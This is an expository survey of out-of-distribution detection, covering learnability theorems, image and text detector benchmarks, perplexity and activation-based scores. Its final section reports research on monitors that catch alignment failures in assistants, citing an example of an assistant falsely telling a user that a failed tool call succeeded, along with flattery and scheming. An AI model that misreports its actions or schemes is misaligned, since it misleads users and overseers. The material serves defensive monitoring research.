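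A more informative result limits how unevenly the inputs can be spread. It assumes that an equal mixture of the two sources has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ relative to a known reference measure of finite total volume, and that some rule in a family of limited complexity separates the sources perfectly. A short argument shows why this helps:

1. Among the rules that accept all the samples, the learner picks the one with the smallest volume. With enough samples, it rejects at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of normal inputs.
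2. Normal inputs have a density of at least $2/b$ wherever they occur, so the normal region that the rule leaves out has a volume of at most $b\varepsilon/2$.
3. The accepted region is no larger than the true normal region, so any foreign region it includes also has a volume of at most $b\varepsilon/2$.
4. Foreign inputs have a density of at most $2b$, so the rule accepts at most a share $b^2\varepsilon$ of them.

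With $b=2$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the detector misses at most 4% of foreign inputs. The assumption behind this bound is a looser form of Tax's assumption that outliers are spread evenly, and it again leads to minimum-volume sets.

### A gap too small to notice

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask whether OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a less demanding definition. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that works for every pair. Under non-uniform learnability, the required size can differ from pair to pair, and the learner chooses when to stop drawing samples. They also let the learner use any rule, so overly simple rules can't be the reason it fails.

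Even if the normal and foreign sources don't overlap, normal samples alone may not be enough to learn a detector. Suppose the normal source is uniform between 0 and 1, and a learner stops after 1,000 samples. If we remove a gap of width one billionth from that interval and put the foreign source at a single point $y$ inside it, the learner behaves almost exactly as before, because the chance that any of the original 1,000 samples fell in the gap is only about one in a million. If it tends to accept $y$, it therefore tends to accept the foreign source. The gap could be anywhere, so to avoid this error the learner has to reject nearly every point between 0 and 1, which means rejecting nearly all normal inputs when there is no gap. Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument works with a smaller gap.

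Garov and Chaudhuri show that for every learner, there is some pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions on which its expected risk is at least $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of inputs that are out-of-distribution. This bound is 0.25 when half of the inputs are out-of-distribution. The rules needed to separate these pairs perfectly each accept every point in the interval except one, and this family of rules has a VC dimension of 1. The result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

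Their "No Free Lunch" theorem concerns collections of pairs that can divide arbitrarily many inputs into normal and foreign in every possible way, with any probabilities on each side. Suppose a random $2N$ of $3N$ such inputs are normal, the rest are foreign, and the learner gets $N$ normal samples. At least $N$ normal inputs remain unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the $N$ foreign ones. If it rejects everything unseen, it rejects at least half of the normal inputs, so its risk is at least $(1-\pi)/2$. If it accepts everything unseen, it accepts all the foreign inputs, so its risk is $\pi$. No learner can guarantee a risk below the smaller of these two numbers. If 1% of inputs are foreign, this limit is only 0.01, which a detector can achieve by accepting everything.

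### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri's other results depend on what the learner may assume about the two sources. A source's support is, roughly, the region where its inputs can occur.

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the pair? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports don't overlap | No | No |
| Supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the normal region |
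| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Only with such a limit |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex normal region, and normal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with such a limit |

"Smooth" here means that the density $f$ is Hölder continuous with known constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so $|f(x)-f(y)|\le C|x-y|^\gamma$. This rules out the tiny gap. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and $C=400$, and the foreign source lies entirely in one gap on a line. Its density is zero at both ends and can't rise faster than 400 per unit, so the gap must be at least 0.1 wide for the density to integrate to 1. Enough samples will reveal a gap of that size.

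If the normal region is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every input in the convex hull of the samples is normal. But if nearly all normal inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample excludes nearly all of them. Requiring the normal inputs to have a probability density rules out this case, because the edge then has zero probability.

A detector that is guaranteed to work eventually, given enough samples, can still fail with the samples available. Balestriero and colleagues found that the convex hull of the training images contained almost none of the test images, so a detector that accepted only inputs inside the hull would have rejected nearly all of them.

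### Three samples on a line

The learners in these proofs accept an input only if no foreign source that fits the assumptions and the samples could have produced it. Suppose the inputs are numbers, normal and foreign inputs are always more than 1 apart, and the samples are 0, 0.5 and 3. Then no number within 1 of a sample can be foreign. This gives the intervals $[-1, 1]$, $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $[2, 4]$. The first two overlap, so the detector accepts $[-1, 1.5]$ and $[2, 4]$.

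This is a nearest-neighbour one-class rule, which accepts an input if the closest training example is at most 1 away. It rejects 1.75, which is 1.25 from both 0.5 and 3. That may be a false alarm, but a foreign source could produce inputs there without violating the assumption. With another training example at 1.75, the rule would accept every input between 0.5 and 3.

If the assumption is true, the rule never accepts a foreign input, however few samples it has. More samples only reduce false alarms. To bound the number needed, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the normal region into cells so small that one sample makes its whole cell safe to accept. With $n$ dimensions, a region of diameter $R$ and a separation of $\tau$, there are fewer than $M=(2\sqrt{n}\,R/\tau)^n$ cells, and about $\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$ samples are enough for a risk of $\varepsilon$. On a line with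 $R=10$ and $\tau=1$, a risk of 5% requires about 2,400 samples by this bound. With 3,072 dimensions and the same ratio, $M$ is about $10^{9353}$. Real photographs occupy very few of these cells, so the bound is far too high for them, but we can't tell by how much without studying the photographs.

The developer can measure from normal data how large the radius must be to accept 95% of new normal inputs, but this measurement doesn't determine whether foreign inputs fall outside that radius. If the true separation were only 0.8, a foreign source could lie at 1.4, and the detector would accept all inputs from it.

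### Other assumptions, other detectors

The same three samples give a different detector if the developer instead knows that the normal region is a single interval. The smallest interval that contains the samples is $[0,3]$, and every other candidate contains it, so the cautious rule accepts $[0,3]$. This detector accepts 1.75, which the first rejected, and rejects 3.9, which the first accepted. The samples alone don't determine which detector is right.

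*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this version of the problem, in which the normal region belongs to a known family and the learner sees only examples from inside it. Learning with one sample size for all cases is known to be possible if and only if the collection of all overlaps of finitely many members of the family has finite VC dimension. When this condition holds, the cautious rule works.

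Intervals can be learned from examples of one class alone, because overlaps of intervals are also intervals, which have a finite VC dimension. Straight-line boundaries, like the one between Tax's apples and pears, cannot, because the overlaps of their half-planes include polygons with any number of sides, which have an infinite VC dimension. No learner can find such a line from apples alone, though one can with examples of both fruits.

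The new theorem is about proper learners, which must return a member of the family of possible normal regions. In one example, the family consists of $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and every set $\{1,2,i\}$ with $i$ at least 3. A learner that has seen only 1s and 2s can't return the cautious answer, $\{1,2\}$, because that set isn't in the family. It can instead return $\{1,2,i\}$ with $i$ chosen at random from a long list, which makes it unlikely to accept any particular foreign input.

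Ben-David and colleagues prove that proper learning is possible exactly when the family has a finite VC dimension and mistakes can always be spread out in this way, using a list whose length depends only on the required accuracy. The example refutes Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that the cautious answer must always belong to the family. They also construct a family with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can learn, even if the sample size can depend on the normal region.

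### Why detectors still work on benchmarks

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, in which an opponent who knows the learning method effectively picks the pair of sources and can place the foreign one in a region that the samples miss. Benchmarks use a few fixed pairs, and their foreign sources, such as house numbers, were not chosen to exploit a particular detector's weaknesses. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that an average-case theory would give more positive results. They concede that theory, including their own, does not yet explain how well detectors do across so many applications.

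Researchers also know how earlier detectors did on the same benchmarks when they develop new ones. A method that assumes the wrong kind of out-of-distribution input gets poor results and attracts less interest. Even a detector fitted only to in-distribution data may therefore do well partly because its designers had seen out-of-distribution data.

Separation between the sources probably explains more. Fang and colleagues note that far-OOD tests usually combine new classes with a different style of image. They also note that a nearest-neighbour detector converges to the best possible detector if the sources are a fixed distance apart and the input space is closed and bounded. Near-OOD sources may overlap, and their theory does not settle whether detection is feasible in that case. Consistent with this, most detectors do better in tests on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones.

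But a detector may separate the images in a benchmark by differences between the collections rather than between the objects. When Lee and colleagues applied PLUM to boxes that contained no object, it still distinguished PASCAL-VOC images from one of the foreign collections with an AUROC of 0.735. They also tested SAFE, an earlier detector that trains a small network on selected features. When they took the known and unknown objects from the same collection, SAFE's AUROC fell by 0.28, roughly to chance, while PLUM's barely changed. A car's camera records known and unknown objects in the same style, so a detector that relies on differences between collections would lose that advantage on the road.

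## Do a classifier's outputs and features contain the needed information?

Many detectors score the features or outputs that a classifier computes from an input, rather than the input itself. They can therefore detect only the differences between normal and out-of-distribution inputs that this computation preserves. If the computation loses a difference, neither a better formula nor more normal examples can recover it.

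A classifier's output indicates which known label fits best, and its features describe whatever helps to separate the known labels. Neither has to look unusual for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Li and colleagues, who also showed that a better model of normal data can be a worse detector, consider this a basic flaw in using classifiers for OOD detection.

To illustrate this, they trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs overlap almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A photograph of a dog contains plenty of evidence that it isn't a cat, but the network didn't need it to separate its three classes. Long and colleagues found much the same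 when they merged 100 dog breeds into one class and tested on new breeds.

Dogs are a hard case, though, because they have fur and legs, which probably help the network separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks. House numbers have neither, so they could well produce unusual features in the same network. How much information survives depends on the network and on the foreign inputs, and researchers have to measure it.

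### An oracle trained on the foreign images

Li and colleagues tested whether a network's features contain the needed information by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of ImageNet-1K images and foreign images, labeled by source. They tested the oracle on further images from the same two sources and treated its AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. Using the features of four common networks, the oracle couldn't clearly separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of new classes.

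The oracle gives only a rough upper limit. Its boundary in feature space is flat, and a curved one might separate images that it can't, so the limit could be too low. It could also be too high, because the oracle can use differences between the two collections that have nothing to do with the objects in the images.

Ordinary detectors do worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of foreign image. Suppose foreign images differ from normal ones by two standard deviations on one feature and not at all on 99 others. A detector that uses only the first feature's squared distance from its average has an AUROC of 0.86. Another detector might add up the squared distances for all 100 features, as the Mahalanobis distance does when features are uncorrelated. Its totals average 100 for normal images and 104 for foreign ones, but they have standard deviations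 of 14 or 15, so the AUROC falls to about 0.58.

Li and colleagues used foreign images to choose 32 to 256 directions in feature space. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions differed between foreign datasets. The 32 that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect Textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. A developer with only normal images can't tell which directions to keep.

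Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets, including scanned documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier trained on labeled normal and anomalous examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. The gap was small for office memos, where the AUROC was 0.985 with labels and 0.937 for the Mahalanobis distance. It was much larger for posts about Macintosh hardware, where the AUROC was 0.88 with labels and between 0.51 and 0.60 without. In these tests, the information was mostly present, but fitting a detector to normal data alone did not reliably extract it.

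Balachandran also shows that a benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. In an earlier version of the memo test, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test counted memos as foreign, but the network had trained on them and the detector's normal examples included them, so the detector was right to accept them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and refitted everything, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

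### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

Output scores also do not reliably separate uncertainty about which label fits from uncertainty about whether any label fits. Many ImageNet-1K photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that networks were much less certain about them than about other normal images. Although these photographs come from the same source as the training data, output scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

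The opposite error also occurs. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence had the same spread as for real trucks. On larger networks, output scores were about as bad as chance at detecting the "striped" images in Textures. This result is weaker evidence because some of those images show zebras, a known class.

The largest probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% over 14 networks and three foreign datasets. The averages for the maximum logit, entropy and energy were also above 60%.

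Li and colleagues found even higher rates for a language task. They used a version of the language model BART trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar data. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 of every output score was at least 95%, no better than accepting inputs at random. On pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text, they report values from 83% to 88% in their table but above 92% in their main text.

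The caption pairs are a questionable test of detection. They use the same three labels as the training data, so they are in-distribution under the rule about unseen labels, and a network that handles a new style of text well should stay confident. Li and colleagues make a related point about images. Developers design networks so that harmless changes, such as moving an object within the picture, don't affect the output. The better this works, the less information the output contains about such changes.

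### What an imperfect detector is worth

At an FPR95 of 66.5%, the detector catches about a third of foreign images while rejecting 5% of normal ones. Rejecting images at random at the same rate would catch only 5% of the foreign ones. The detector may be worthwhile if someone only has to look again at a rejected photograph, but not if each rejection stops a vehicle.

Results are better on images that differ greatly from the training data. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the ASH method reached an AUROC of 0.957 for far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, well above the result from using the largest class probability as the score. ASH removes many of a network's feature values and rescales the rest before computing an output score, so it needs no OOD images for training. The classifier must therefore retain a good deal of information about far-OOD images.

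But ASH did worse for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 0.753, well below that of the largest probability. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best across datasets, as one would expect if the useful features differ between tasks.

Training on more varied images can help too. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822. They suggest that varied training images make a network less likely to rely on accidental patterns, which out-of-distribution images may also contain.

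### Uncertainty about the network's weights

Another approach is to ask how much several networks disagree. The training data usually leave some doubt about the right weights, so a developer can train several networks, or estimate a probability distribution over the weights of one. If $\bar p$ is the average of their output distributions and $H$ is entropy, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

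$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\text{average of } H(p)}_{\text{uncertainty within each network}}+\underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{disagreement between networks}}$$

Suppose two networks both return (0.5, 0.5) for a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog. Their average output has an entropy of 0.69, all of it from uncertainty within each network. For an aeroplane, one network might return (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The average and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. A detector that measures this disagreement could accept the ambiguous animal and reject the aeroplane. A score based only on the average output can't do this because the average is the same for both inputs.

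Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the developer collects more normal data, even though foreign inputs remain just as foreign. Suppose 100 training photographs determine a weight to within about 0.1, and the aeroplane has a value of 10 on the corresponding feature. The feature's contribution to the logit is then uncertain by about 1. With 10,000 photographs, the uncertainty typically falls to 0.01 for the weight and 0.1 for the logit, so networks that fit the data give almost the same output for the aeroplane. A detector that measures unfamiliarity by disagreement would therefore treat aeroplanes as familiar after training on enough photographs of cats and dogs.

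They tested this by training only the last layer of a network, on fixed features, to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and detection got worse until it was close to a single network's.

The argument assumes that enough normal data will determine every weight that matters. Suppose one feature is zero for every cat and dog but large for wings. Photographs of cats and dogs can't determine the weight on that feature, however many there are, so networks' outputs could still differ on aeroplanes. But the aeroplane's features would then differ from normal ones, and a feature-based detector could use that difference directly. If foreign and normal inputs have the same features, neither a feature-based detector nor differences between last layers can separate them.

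### Combining features with outputs

Features and outputs can fail on different images, but two methods that combine them have had mixed results. Li and colleagues rescaled the Mahalanobis distance and the largest probability and added them. The sum beat both of its parts on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate method that turns unusual features into an extra logit, didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either.

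A network computes its outputs from its features, so the outputs contain no information about the input that the features lack. Adding them to the features can only give more weight to the directions in feature space that matter for the known classes. This helps if out-of-distribution images differ from the training images in those directions, but otherwise it adds noise.

Wang and Xiao prove that no change to a score can help in every case. Suppose the old score ranks input $x$ as more normal than input $y$, and the new one doesn't. If $x$ is the only normal input and $y$ the only foreign one, the old score has an AUROC of 1 and the new one has 0.5 or 0. So any new score that reverses or ties even one pair does worse for some choice of sources.

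This theorem applies equally to good and bad changes, so it is no reason to avoid combinations. A developer cares about the sources that are likely to occur, and on current ImageNet-1K benchmarks, CADRef and Scale, which both use the features, do better than the plain output scores. But Wang and Xiao also tried moving each image's features towards the known classes before scoring it. One version of this rule raised AUROC on validation images but lowered it on the benchmarks, because it raised the scores of foreign images too.

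### Larger networks and more training data

If a network's features depend on what it had to learn, training it on more varied data should produce more useful features. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, a method that learns features from a very large collection of unlabeled images. They kept these features fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. In every comparison, this network detected out-of-distribution images better than a network of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

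Li and colleagues' own results also show a large improvement. The table gives FPR95 for a standard network trained on ImageNet-1K and for the largest DINOv2 network they tested.

| Foreign images | Score | ResNet-50 | Largest DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | Largest probability | 77% | 56% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Maximum logit | 80% | 45% |
| Textures | Largest probability | 66% | 48% |
| Textures | Maximum logit | 54% | 34% |

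The 34% FPR95 on Textures may be close to the best possible result. If a quarter of those images show an ImageNet-1K class, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of normal images would still have an FPR95 of about 24%.

Li and colleagues emphasise the remaining error. On ImageNet-OOD, even an oracle using the largest network's features had an AUROC below 0.95, and the oracle's AUROC rose very slowly as networks grew. Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle, and using out-of-distribution images to choose the right features would have closed much of the gap.

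Pretraining also makes it less clear which images are foreign. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a collection with many more classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than expected from their accuracy. These networks had already trained on the ImageNet-OOD classes, which were foreign only to the final stage of training. Such a network may be good at recognising objects outside the 1,000 classes, but the test is weak evidence of how well it would detect objects it has never encountered.

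A recent test set, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It starts from 2,597 images in ImageNet-1K's validation set that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each one and kept 655 that they could identify as something else. One image, which ImageNet-1K had labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

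They tested 21 detectors on standard classifiers, including networks with features from DINOv2 and its successor. They also tested other detectors on networks that match images with text. No combination had an FPR95 below 51%. For the best network, the lowest FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, the hand-checked set by Bitterwolf and colleagues, so current networks do far better on ordinary new classes than on these images.

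Because the foreign and normal images come from one collection, a detector can't use differences in how people gathered them, as it can on most benchmarks. But the foreign images are unusually easy to mistake for normal ones, since people accepted the wrong labels for them when building ImageNet-1K. The training images went through a similar process and probably contain similar errors, so a network may have learned to call such fish electric rays. The foreign images are in-distribution if judged by their source, and count as foreign only under the rule about unseen labels.

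### Perplexity and unfamiliar text

A language model has no fixed list of classes. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability distribution over the next token. To score a whole text of $L$ tokens, researchers usually compute its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l\mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the perplexity is about 2.5, as if it had been choosing among two or three equally likely tokens each time.

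The perplexity of a prompt measures how probable the input is, so a detector that rejects high-perplexity prompts is a density model of the kind that failed on house numbers. The perplexity of the model's answer instead measures how confident the model was in what it wrote, much like a classifier's largest output probability.

An input's perplexity partly reflects how familiar the input is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a substitute for checking the training data, which are rarely public. For OLMo, whose training text is available, the paper reports that the perplexity it assigns to statements is highly correlated with how often their word sequences occur in that text. But perplexity also depends on wording, so it may be low for a strange request in ordinary words and high for a familiar one full of spelling mistakes.

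### Summaries and translations

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared outputs with internal activations on two tasks with clearly defined training data. One model was trained to summarise BBC news articles, and its out-of-distribution inputs were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The other translated English into French, and its out-of-distribution inputs included film subtitles, medical texts and software manuals. None of the detectors in the table trained on out-of-distribution text.

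| Detector | Summaries, AUROC | Summaries, FPR95 | Translation, AUROC | Translation, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.64 | 63% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis, input activations | 0.88 | 40% | 0.71 | 80% |
| AP-OOD, input activations | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |
| AP-OOD, output activations | 0.96 | 16% | 0.77 | 70% |

Internal activations worked far better than perplexity for summaries, but perplexity did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance for translation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the number of good answers each task allows. An English sentence has few correct French translations, so low confidence suggests that something is wrong. An article has many good summaries, so the model spreads its probability across them even when the article is familiar. The ImageNet-1K photographs with several valid labels cause the same problem for a classifier.

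A model can also be confident about a useless answer. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict after its first words, so its perplexity is low. This may help explain why perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

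The usual Mahalanobis detector averages the activations of all tokens in a text, which can lose information. Suppose each token has two activations, and normal texts contain one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts contain one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), although no token from a foreign text resembles a normal one. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. It learns from normal texts which tokens to weight heavily in each average, then measures how far a text's averages are from those of the training data.

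This is good evidence that a text model's activations can contain information that simpler detectors miss. But the translation results are still poor, since even the best detector accepted 70% of foreign texts. Some of those were news and discussion texts close to the training data, which a detector arguably should accept.

### When the training data cover almost everything

These two models each had one narrow task. Hofmann and colleagues point out that it is harder to say what is in-distribution for a general-purpose language model. Its training data are often secret and cover an enormous range of text, and it is trained in several stages on different data. A conversation can resemble much of the web text from the first stage but nothing from the later stages, where the model learned how to behave.

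One response is to choose a smaller reference set specific to the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes detectors that fit a bell curve to a model's activations on one task's training examples and score a new answer by its distance from that curve. It treats this distance as a signal of familiarity, not of confidence in the answer. A relative version subtracts the distance to a distribution fitted to general text. If both distributions are bell curves, the difference ranks inputs by a likelihood ratio between the task's data and general text.

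*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as the reference set and treats harmful ones as out-of-distribution. Three separate networks each turn a prompt into a vector, and the method doesn't use the activations of the language model it protects. For each network, it computes four numbers that describe where the prompt lies among its neighbours. A one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture, fitted only to harmless prompts, then gives the final score.

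The method flagged 2% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% for the best alternative, when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval dataset. This comparison favours the one-class method because the harmless prompts were requests to an assistant and the offensive texts came from a different collection, so the detector could succeed by recognising the type of text. A specialised safety model is designed to detect harm and gains nothing from that difference. However, Ganguly and colleagues also report a 75% reduction in wrongly refused prompts on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, and that result is harder to explain this way.

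### Monitoring an assistant for new kinds of failure

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unfamiliarity can help catch bad behaviour by an assistant. Developers often use a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Like the network trained only on cats and dogs, it has to choose one of its labels even when a conversation resembles neither the safe nor the unsafe training examples.

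In one of their examples, every training conversation that calls an outside tool is safe, and every call succeeds. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model treats the conversation as safe because it contains a tool call. A detector of unfamiliar text can flag it because the error message is unlike the training data.

Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models for this test, because the training data of existing ones might already include the failures. They used a restricted set of conversations and tested the models on seven kinds of failure left out of it, including deception about tool calls, extreme flattery and scheming. The underlying language models' original training data may have described such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less, because a guard model learns what counts as unsafe during the later guard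 training.

With thresholds set so that few familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm, the guard model alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding detectors based on perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

Those thresholds don't limit false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless conversations, so Feng and colleagues included a separate test set of safe conversations translated into Swahili, which a detector of unfamiliar text could flag just because of the language. They suggest that developers add such conversations to the training data when they find them, so that the detector stops flagging them.
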